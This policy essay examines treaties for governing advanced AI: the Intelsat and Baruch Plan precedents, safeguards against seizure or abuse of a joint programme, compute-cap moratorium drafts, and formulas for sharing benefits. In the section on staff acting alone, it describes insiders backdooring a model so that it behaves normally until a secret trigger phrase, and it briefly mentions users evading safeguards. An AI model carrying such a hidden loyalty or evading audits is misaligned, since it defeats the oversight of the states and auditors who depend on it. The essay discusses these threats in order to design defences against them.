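In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T told regulators that it planned a worldwide satellite system. The US government feared that the system would serve mainly rich countries, and it wanted to win over the developing world before the Soviet Union did. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone. Congress instead created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 and instructed it to work with other nations. Within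 a month the government had decided to negotiate outside the UN, because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each and the Soviet Union to stall.

The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964 and took effect the same day, since it needed only two governments. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives COMSAT 61 per cent of the votes (Forethought's history has 60.1), Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. These shares came from estimates of international telephone traffic. As countries joined, everyone's share would shrink in proportion, but the newcomers could hold at most 17 per cent in total. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 per cent.

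Yet the United States couldn't decide the most important questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 per cent at the original shares. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the committee had not decided certain urgent matters within 60 days, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply without the Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

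COMSAT, the largest shareholder, also managed the network on everyone's behalf. The European countries accepted this partly because the agreement was temporary. It set a 1970 target for a permanent agreement, which states signed in 1971 and which took effect in February 1973.

The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), ended American control. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board of governors, however much it used the network, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors. The board could make a decision with two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but it now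 needed three allies to block a decision by the second route. An assembly where each country had one vote considered general policy, while the board kept control of satellites and contracts. COMSAT's management contract ended in 1979.

Membership grew from the 19 countries listed in 1964 to about 100 in 1980. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977, but only after the government in Taiwan had withdrawn at the end of 1976. This is still a hopeful precedent for Forethought's wish to bring in China later.

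By the 1980s private companies could compete with Intelsat. In 1984 President Reagan decided that more competition would serve the national interest, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The new companies complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages because it was an intergovernmental body whose owners included national telephone companies. Intelsat's own leaders came to think that a private company could make decisions faster, and in July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and financial assets to one. A small intergovernmental body remained to supervise the company. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, as amended for the privatisation, requires the company to serve the whole world, keep connecting customers who depend on it and offer access without discrimination. The supervisory body's director can take the company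 to arbitration.

### How far the model fits AI

Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead may accept limits on its votes, even when it could go ahead alone. A treaty could adopt Intelsat's list of decisions that need allied support, its cap on one member's votes, and its rule that stops a few members from blocking everyone else.

The temporary agreement is harder to copy. The United States and its partners all expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for better terms. A lead in AI might grow instead, particularly if AI took over much of the research. The leading state would then have less reason to renegotiate after AGI than it had when it promised to.

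Intelsat's members also controlled an essential part of the network, since they could own the ground stations on their territory. Even the United States needed other governments' consent to reach their populations. An AI model, by contrast, can do most of its work inside a single data centre. Forethought's plan is meant to recreate some of this dependence by spreading the computers and the encrypted weights among the founders.

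Other features of Intelsat would be dangerous to copy. Its contracts generally had to let every member use the resulting inventions free of charge within the system, apart from those concerning rockets. A similar rule for AI would spread the knowledge needed to build a rival to the programme. One commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that preventing the technology from spreading might be impossible in any multilateral project, which could be enough to rule out such a project. Intelsat could also tolerate competitors, since a rival satellite network like the one the Soviet Union started in 1971 put nobody in danger. Members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, but its assembly could only make recommendations. A similarly weak rule for AI could allow a dangerous rival programme.

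An AI programme would need safeguards that Intelsat, a satellite network, did not need. If the United States had seized Intelsat, other countries would have lost telephone calls, television and money. A state that seized the only AGI might gain a permanent military and economic advantage over every other member.

### Checks on the programme itself

The table tests seven possible safeguards against three kinds of abuse.

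| Safeguard | The host state seizes the facility | A majority of members abuses its votes | The staff act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split custody of the weights | Good for stored weights, poor for a running model | Good if the majority has too few of the key-holders | Good against theft from storage |
| Independent auditors | They can warn others until the host expels them | Useful if the minority appoints some of them | Probably the best safeguard |
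| Limits on what a model may be ordered to do | Poor, because the host could retrain it | Good if the majority can't change the limits | Poor against those who train it |
| Courts | Poor, because the host can ignore a ruling | Good against clear breaches, but slow | They can punish people afterwards |
| Duties to publish | Little help | They make abuse harder to hide | Little help, since the staff would hide their actions |
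| An expiry date | No help | It gives the minority leverage at renewal | No help |
| A right to withdraw | Too late to help | Useful if the others need the departing member | No help |

No safeguard works well in all three columns, and the first column is the weakest.

### If the host state seizes the facility

States have seized international assets on their territory before. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, whose largest shareholder was the British government. Britain, France and Israel invaded but had to withdraw, and Egypt kept the canal. Members would have even less chance of recovering a data centre seized by the United States, because no coalition of them could take it back by force. A small host such as Singapore would find it harder to keep a seized site, but would also be less able to defend the site against a great power.

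Splitting the weights would at least deny the host a usable copy. Forethought suggests a method invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. To require two holders to recover a secret number, the programme would draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each holder a different point on the line. Two holders could combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one holder alone would learn nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders, the programme would use a curve that takes six points to determine. In practice it would probably encrypt the weights and split only the key. If each of the nine founders had one point, the host would need five others to unlock a stored model.

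Encryption would not fully protect the weights, because chips need them decrypted to run a model. If soldiers entered the building during normal operation, the decrypted weights would be in the machines' memory. Some chips protect their memory from other software and from the machine's owner, but a government with physical possession of the chips and plenty of time might well defeat that protection.

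The founders' switches for shutting down the data centres are meant for this situation. A switch that depends on a signal from abroad is easy to defeat, because the host can cut the connection first. It would be safer for the machines to stop automatically unless members kept renewing their permission. But then a dispute or a broken cable could stop the programme, and if every founder's permission were required, each could veto its operation regardless of the voting rules. Forethought's draft does not specify how many leaders would have to agree to a shutdown.

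Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept the switches. It suggests a milder alternative, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if the others broke the agreement. Under the main plan, half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so a host that seized its half could not immediately use the rest. But the United States could add chips from its own technology companies, and destroying the foreign half would then only slow it down.

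Auditors, courts and publication duties depend on the host's cooperation, so they would mostly fail at this point. They could still help earlier, for example if auditors reported that the host was replacing foreign guards with its own troops. Members would then have to decide whether a suspicion was enough reason to shut down the programme.

### If a majority abuses its votes

A majority could order the programme to spy on a minority's politicians, write cyberweapons for its own members or deny a critic access to its models. States outside the programme might have little power to respond. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a government can take over a company that is becoming too powerful, while other states can threaten a government with war or withhold chip-making equipment. Both threats work less well against a group of states, which is stronger than a single state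 and may contain the whole chip industry. Sharing control among more governments thus reduces the danger from any one of them but leaves fewer outside to resist the group.

The programme could build some protection into the models. Forethought's draft would bar models from being loyal to any single country or person, and changing such limits would be a major decision requiring a two-thirds majority. A bare majority could not remove the limits, but a two-thirds majority that wanted to abuse its power could remove them first. A stronger treaty would include a few prohibitions that no ordinary vote could change, such as a ban on using models to overthrow a member's government. But if researchers later found that one of these prohibitions was badly worded, correcting it would be as difficult as removing it.

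The minority should also have some say in who checks the programme. Auditors whose jobs depend on the majority are unlikely to report its misconduct. An assembly with one vote per state could appoint the auditors, as the assembly of Intelsat's successor appoints a financial auditor. The programme could publish its major decisions, its rules for models and summaries of its incidents without revealing the models' weights. A court could then judge whether the treaty allowed what the majority had done. Intelsat's members agreed in 1964 to submit legal disputes to an impartial tribunal. Forethought's draft has no court, so the members accused of abuse would vote on enforcement.

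An expiry date would give the minority leverage if the majority needed its consent to continue the treaty. Forethought would replace its temporary treaty within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft has no provision for what would happen if states could not agree on a replacement. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one took effect. This prevented a gap but allowed anyone who liked the interim terms to delay. If the AI treaty ended, its ban on development outside the programme would end too. States could avoid this by letting the programme's authority to train new models expire while keeping the ban.

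Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice if they paid what they owed. Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, and under the Vienna Convention, states can generally withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A right to leave would make the majority more careful with a member that supplied essential chips or staff, but not with a poor country that supplied neither. If a state in the minority left, the rest of the minority would also have fewer votes.

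### If the staff act alone

The staff who build and run the models might copy the weights, start an unauthorised training run or secretly train a model to obey them. Political control offers little protection against this, because the member states would not know it was happening.

Split keys would stop a lone thief from opening a stored model, but not an engineer operating a running one. The programme could require two people from different teams to approve access, and could keep activity records that neither could alter. Auditors would need to see those records directly and run their own tests, because a report by the staff would be weak evidence. Even so, a hidden loyalty could be hard to find. Someone who helped train the model might make it behave normally until it received a secret phrase, which the auditors would be unlikely to guess.

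The threat of prison could deter some misconduct, but would be much less useful once somebody had sent the weights abroad. The culprits might also be working for their own governments, so an apparent staff conspiracy could be the first stage of a seizure by the host government. Choosing teams from rival countries would make either plot harder to organise, but would give more governments a chance to place a spy inside the programme.

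## How would development outside the programme be prevented?

The published drafts would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and track the chips that such runs need. This could work as long as dangerous AI takes thousands of specialised chips. Better algorithms lower that number every year, so the treaty would have to keep reducing its limit and probably restrict some research too. Enforcing the ban against a great power would be even harder, and the same difficulty helped defeat the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

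The programme can pause over a safety problem without losing its lead only if a moratorium stops everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The moratorium therefore has to bind companies, armed forces and countries that have no leading AI developer today.

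### Why the drafts regulate chips

Training an advanced model takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad unnoticed, but compute requires chips, which fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, governments can withhold it, and both can measure it.

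Few companies can make the most advanced chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors they use. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Monitoring these companies would cover most new chips, though China is building its own supply chain.

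Drafters limit compute as a rough substitute for limiting what models can do. Limits on abilities would match the danger more closely, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the compute in advance, and more compute tends to produce more capable models.

### From a threshold to an inspection

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of checking compliance. In the more detailed drafts, the checking would go roughly as follows:

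1. States agree on a training threshold, above which nobody outside the programme may train a model.
2. Chip makers and owners register their AI chips and report sales and transfers.
3. Owners keep all large groups of chips in declared data centres. Anyone who runs an undeclared one has then broken the treaty, whatever the chips are doing.
4. Developers report medium-sized training runs before they start.
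5. Inspectors visit the sites, and cameras and power measurements help to show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.
6. Governments protect staff who report hidden chips or forbidden training, and offer them asylum if necessary.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now and cites the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines site visits with records of nuclear material, cameras and satellite images. However, inspections need many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which rival states would probably want to come close to, are not yet feasible. They would include short-notice visits, hardware tests and monitoring designed to catch active deception.

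### Two drafts of a moratorium

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, from 2023, is the simpler of the two main drafts. States would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and information security. The ban covers military as well as civilian systems. It also covers possession and use, so developers would have to give up models they had already trained.

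The draft's enforcement provisions are weak. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware, refer suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, and negotiate an inspection agency later. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so it could enter into force without binding any country capable of developing advanced AI outside the programme.

The draft does point towards joint development. The future agency would study how to control very powerful AI, and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Combined with MAGIC, the draft would come fairly close to a single programme with a moratorium on development outside it.

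The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is much more detailed.

| | Compute cap (2023) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | New models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training for existing ones |
| Allowed under supervision | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, under national rules | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
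| Chips | States report large concentrations | States register every group larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days |
| Who checks | An agency that states would negotiate later | A technical body, and the United States and China separately |
| Countries outside | No specific measures | Export controls, then sanctions, with force as a last resort |
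| Leaving | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice and removal of the chips |

The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the register would include very few private individuals. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, although some would have to move small clusters into larger monitored sites and use them remotely. They could also keep running existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the banned level and had openly released the weights of many, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting further training instead of trying to recall those models.

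The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. A challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice, would also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A second version of the draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, removes this loophole by letting a simple majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. That council would include the five permanent members of the Security Council. This arrangement is fairer in principle, but a great power unwilling to be outvoted by a rival's allies would probably not sign.

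In both versions, countries that stay outside would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give governments a reason to join. In the version with the US–China council, they could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, unless the members forbade that too. If a country nevertheless worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, and finally destroy the hardware by military force. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks.

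Scher and colleagues base the use of force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many international lawyers would reject a reading broad enough to include it. The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the sort of catastrophe the treaty should prevent.

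The draft also allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. Governments are more likely to accept this, but it weakens inspections at the sites where a secret project would be most worrying.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking AI chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be worse. This is a reasonable defence of a ban that leaves nobody with superintelligence, but it is weaker for a treaty whose own programme might build it, because the same surveillance would then protect a monopoly.

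### A fixed limit gets weaker

The main technical objection to a fixed limit is that it weakens as training an equally capable model takes less and less compute.

Estimates of the speed vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold reduction each year, Scher and colleagues use threefold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. The speed is hard to estimate partly because capability has no natural unit. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar compute, the estimated yearly improvement ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own scale.

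Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r every year. After t years, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take:

10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could be trained within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after t = ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

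| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until a 10²⁶ FLOP model fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 1.1 |

To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, states would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to 10²² over the same period. The ban would then begin at the level where monitoring now begins in Scher and colleagues' draft.

The decay might slow under a moratorium. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: adopting the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from companies using more compute each year, which the treaty would stop. But the finding relies partly on extrapolation, so drafters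 could not safely count on it.

The drafts' first answer is to let states lower the limit. The 2023 compute cap provides for a review conference at least once a year. If the compute needed falls threefold between meetings, the limit will end up three times as high as it should be. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers have suggested reviews every couple of months, which at that rate would reduce the error to about 20 per cent. At the sixtyfold rate, the limit would still be twice as high as it should be after two months. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

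Lowering the limit works only while inspectors can find the computers that could train dangerous models. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if one ordinary consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, although they call this controversial and normally a bad idea. Members would ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or much more capable, as well as the design of better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or new drugs, could continue. One reason for the restriction is that progress can come suddenly. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would usually take roughly two years.

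By one estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Governments could therefore interview many of them and keep track of where they work. A government could enforce the rule more easily against a large laboratory than against a few people with a new idea. The rule would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment they are invented, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech.

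A joint programme's own researchers would make the problem worse by continuing to discover more efficient methods, because each one that leaked would lower the compute an outsider needed. The programme would have to keep these methods secret for as long as the moratorium lasted.

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would have been sufficient if states had adopted it in late 2025. It mainly controls training, because they judged in August 2025 that existing AI did not obviously contribute much to AI research. Once AI can do a substantial part of that research, governments would also have to monitor how people use finished models, which is more intrusive and may be less reliable.

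### From a ban to a joint programme

States could also start with a ban and create the programme later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a ban might end. He assumes a compute limit agreed by China and NATO members, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it. The eight sets of treaties he reviewed, mostly on arms control and the environment, have rules for a state that wants to leave, but none sets out the conditions under which the whole treaty would have served its purpose.

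One condition he considers is the creation of a global AI project, which could raise the limit for itself while everyone else stayed bound by the original one. The project could spend more on safety than competing companies can, and its members could add restrictions as needed. Scher and colleagues likewise list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, along with years of success in alignment research and controls on misuse.

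Finke argues that founding a project would reduce the risk only indirectly, because its members would still have to decide when further development was safe. Finke adds that founding one would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that few governments would choose to create a body that could be more powerful than any one of its members. The condition for lifting the ban might therefore never be met. If the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the ban in force by staying out.

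He grades the idea medium for how well it tracks the risk, high for how easily states could verify it, and low for sovereignty and precedent. The high grade for verification offers limited reassurance, because seeing that a laboratory has opened does not show whether its methods are safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the only condition he grades high for tracking the risk.

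Finke recommends a five-year ban, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the ban for two years or end it. An extension would also need agreement, so a state that wanted to resume could refuse every proposal and wait for the ban to end. This default is dangerous for an exclusive programme, because its competitors could restart development if the negotiations failed.

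He would also let states leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest build of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. He would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. To prepare the US position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, with a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the panel's scientific ideas.

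The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, argued that inspection alone would fail. If states could run their own uranium plants and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge their intentions, and national rivalry would tempt every government to cheat. The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and own the plants that could produce material for bombs. States could still do less dangerous work, such as medical research, under licence. Any dangerous plant outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors could recognise violations much more easily.

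The Authority would also carry out research, so that its inspectors knew at least as much as the people they were inspecting. This is still a good argument for combining a moratorium with a joint programme, because an agency with leading researchers would have a better chance of recognising a new route to dangerous AI than one that only enforced a ban.

The report proposed no punishments. It proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own. The consultants expected the offender to need a year or more to produce a usable arsenal, which would give the others time to react.

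President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but insisted on swift and certain punishment for violators, and on 14 June 1946 he told the commission that no state should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. Until then it would also keep its knowledge of how to make bombs to itself.

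Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Baruch's would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs.

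On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Moscow later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, which the majority considered inadequate. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council, and that November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

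Several things probably doomed the plan. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945 and had good intelligence from inside the American project. Most UN members then sided with the United States, so Soviet leaders expected an Authority run by majority vote to be under American control. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations, and Congress tightened atomic secrecy in August 1946. Baruch insisted on principle that no country should be able to veto punishments, although Acheson thought his language on punishment would only give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the treaty. A more flexible negotiator might have kept the talks going longer, but Stalin probably would not have accepted any plan that stopped him from building a bomb.

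In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew lessons from this history for AI. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that this support may be fragile or cynical, as when governments back a plan because they expect a rival to reject it. Governments' stated support for controlling AI today may be just as fragile. They also found that secrecy often does harm and that technical experts need political skill to have much influence.

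### Does the comparison hold?

Some of the differences favour an AI treaty. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, whereas uranium is found in many countries. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946, so a ban would have either kept the Soviet Union behind or required the Americans to give up weapons they already had. Today both leading countries have advanced AI and neither has superintelligence, so they would be agreeing not to build something, which is usually easier than giving it up.

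Other differences from nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Someone can also copy a trained model onto a disk, which is impossible with a uranium plant. Private companies, not governments, own most advanced AI. And experts still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, whereas every government knew what the bomb could do after Hiroshima.

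The problem of timing has hardly changed since 1946. If the United States kept its best models until inspections worked, China would have to accept being behind in the meantime. If everyone stopped first, each side would have to trust the other before it could check compliance. Scher and colleagues suggest building up in stages, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information, and testing the inspections before the full ban begins. That seems better than either of the 1946 plans, although development would continue during the early stages.

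No one has solved the problem of the veto either. A treaty could bypass the Security Council by having its own council impose sanctions, but it could not force a great power to comply. Acting against the United States or China would risk a severe economic conflict or a war under any voting rule. A treaty could make some penalties automatic, such as the loss of imported chips or of access to the programme's models, but someone would still have to decide whether a breach had occurred, and the accused state would want a veto over that decision. Scher and colleagues let the United States and China keep a veto on the council but also allow any member to take protective action without a vote. This avoids deadlock, but it lets each government decide for itself whether its action is justified.

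The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed giving every side leverage over the others, which may be more promising than better voting rules. Finke mentions proposals in which states would hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt its use by withholding them. He does not assume that states will have such keys, and without them he expects great powers to comply mainly out of concern for their reputation. An AI treaty would also give less warning than the report's consultants expected in 1946, because a state that seized a working data centre would already have the chips it needed and could start a forbidden training run within days.

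## How would benefits and risks be divided among states?

Several of the drafts promise to share the benefits of advanced AI fairly, but none gives a formula for each country's share. Money is easy to divide and sharing it adds little danger, but sharing technical knowledge could help outsiders build the systems that the treaty forbids. Risk is harder to divide because a global catastrophe would also harm countries that never joined, and compensation would be impossible if it killed everyone. The closest precedent for a strong sharing clause is the law of the deep seabed. The leading industrial states refused to accept it until negotiators removed its most demanding terms, and the United States has still not joined.

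### Five things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the ways to share benefits into sharing AI resources (such as compute and know-how), access to AI systems, and money. A joint programme could also let states share in its decisions.

The programme could share the use of its models by running them in its own data centres and answering requests over the internet, as companies do now. It could charge less in poor countries, or offer the service there for free. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar service, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would also supply AI to groups that existing developers serve badly. Leading states would give up chip time and some of their companies' foreign sales. The danger is moderate because the programme could refuse harmful requests and cut off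 abusers, but some users would get round the safeguards, and others could use the answers to train an imitation.

At the start of 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. Even if access were cheap, many of the poorest people would still be unable to use it because they lack an internet connection. About a third of the world's people had no reliable connection, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

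States could receive compute as chips or as time on chips in someone else's data centre. Either way, the leading states would have fewer chips for their own use. Giving chips away would also work against the rest of the treaty, because the moratorium tries to control them. Lending time is safer because the owner can check roughly what kind of work the chips are doing and can end the loan. Compute is of limited use without skilled people, though, and they tend to emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

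Revenue is the most flexible benefit. A government can spend it on AI, or on clinics if those are more urgent. The money adds little to anyone's ability to build dangerous AI unless the government buys chips with it. But revenue sharing is politically vulnerable because the leading states can easily see what it costs them. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 did.

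Technical knowledge ranges from courses on using AI in hospitals, which are cheap and fairly safe, to methods for training the most capable models. These methods are the most dangerous thing the programme could share, because they reduce the compute an outsider needs to train such models and nobody can take them back. Sharing them would also end the leading states' lead. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing AI technology makes a race more likely, because it gives a chance to a country that had been too far behind to compete.

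States would share decisions through votes, seats on the governing bodies and the information that delegates need to use them. This would limit the leading states' freedom of action, but would spread little capability if delegates saw summaries of a model's risks and not its training methods. Having a say in decisions also protects the other four benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could withdraw benefits that poorer countries had come to depend on, or threaten to do so to win concessions. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China and Russia. A treaty open to everyone would have to specify whether the programme could exclude a country in the same way, and for what reasons.

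Sharing clauses might be unnecessary if AI spread quickly through the market. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive distribution from deliberate sharing. Dennis and colleagues find some evidence that it is happening. Prices have fallen, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free models. But they attribute the lower prices partly to competition, which an exclusive programme would end. The case for omitting sharing clauses is therefore much weaker for a treaty that creates a monopoly than for one that leaves companies to compete.

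### The windfall clause

The best-known formula for sharing AI profits is the windfall clause, which EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits to Bostrom. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) developed it into a proposal for companies in *The Windfall Clause*. Each company would promise to give away some of any enormous profits it made, and would do so before any company had a serious prospect of making them. Promising that early has a low expected cost because the company will probably never have to pay.

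The rates work like income tax brackets, but rise with a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year:

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion. They suppose that in 2019 the company had a 1 per cent chance of earning this much every year from 2060 onwards. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 would have been about $650 million, roughly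 one and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

The brackets start very high. If gross world product were $120 trillion, a company would have to earn about $1.65 trillion a year before it owed $100 billion.

Critics object that governments should tax such profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the companies' consent, and it can send money abroad, which most taxes don't. They also worry that companies might use loopholes or break their word. OpenAI started with a somewhat similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and reserved the excess for its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

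Companies that sign the Windfall Clause, a commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, might lose ground to competitors that don't. A treaty could solve this problem by giving one programme the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, so that it would have no legal competitors. The clause uses brackets to raise the share donated as profits grow, and member states could write these into the treaty and apply them to the programme's income. They would still have to decide who gets the money, which O'Keefe and colleagues leave to later research.

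### Four ways to divide 100 billion dollars

Suppose the programme has $100 billion left in one year after paying for research, security and any compensation it owes to companies. That is about half of what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Dividing it equally among the UN's 193 member states would give each state about $518 million, while dividing it equally among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each person about $12.

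The need rule in the table divides the money among low- and middle-income countries according to how many of their people live on less than $3 a day. There are roughly 800 million such people, including about 75 million in India and 17 million in Malawi. The contribution rule divides the surplus in proportion to states' GDP, on the assumption that they finance the programme in the same proportion.

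| Rule | United States | India | Malawi | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal state shares | $518 million | $518 million | $518 million | States are equals, whatever their size |
| Population | $4.2 billion | $17.8 billion | $270 million | Every person has the same claim |
| Need | Nothing | $9.4 billion | $2.1 billion | The worst-off come first |
| Contribution | $26 billion | $3.5 billion | $10 million | Those who pay should get the return |

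The United States does best if benefits are divided by contribution, India if they are divided by population, and Malawi if they are divided by need. Equal shares for every state would favour the smallest countries, with Tuvalu getting more than $50,000 per person and India 35 cents.

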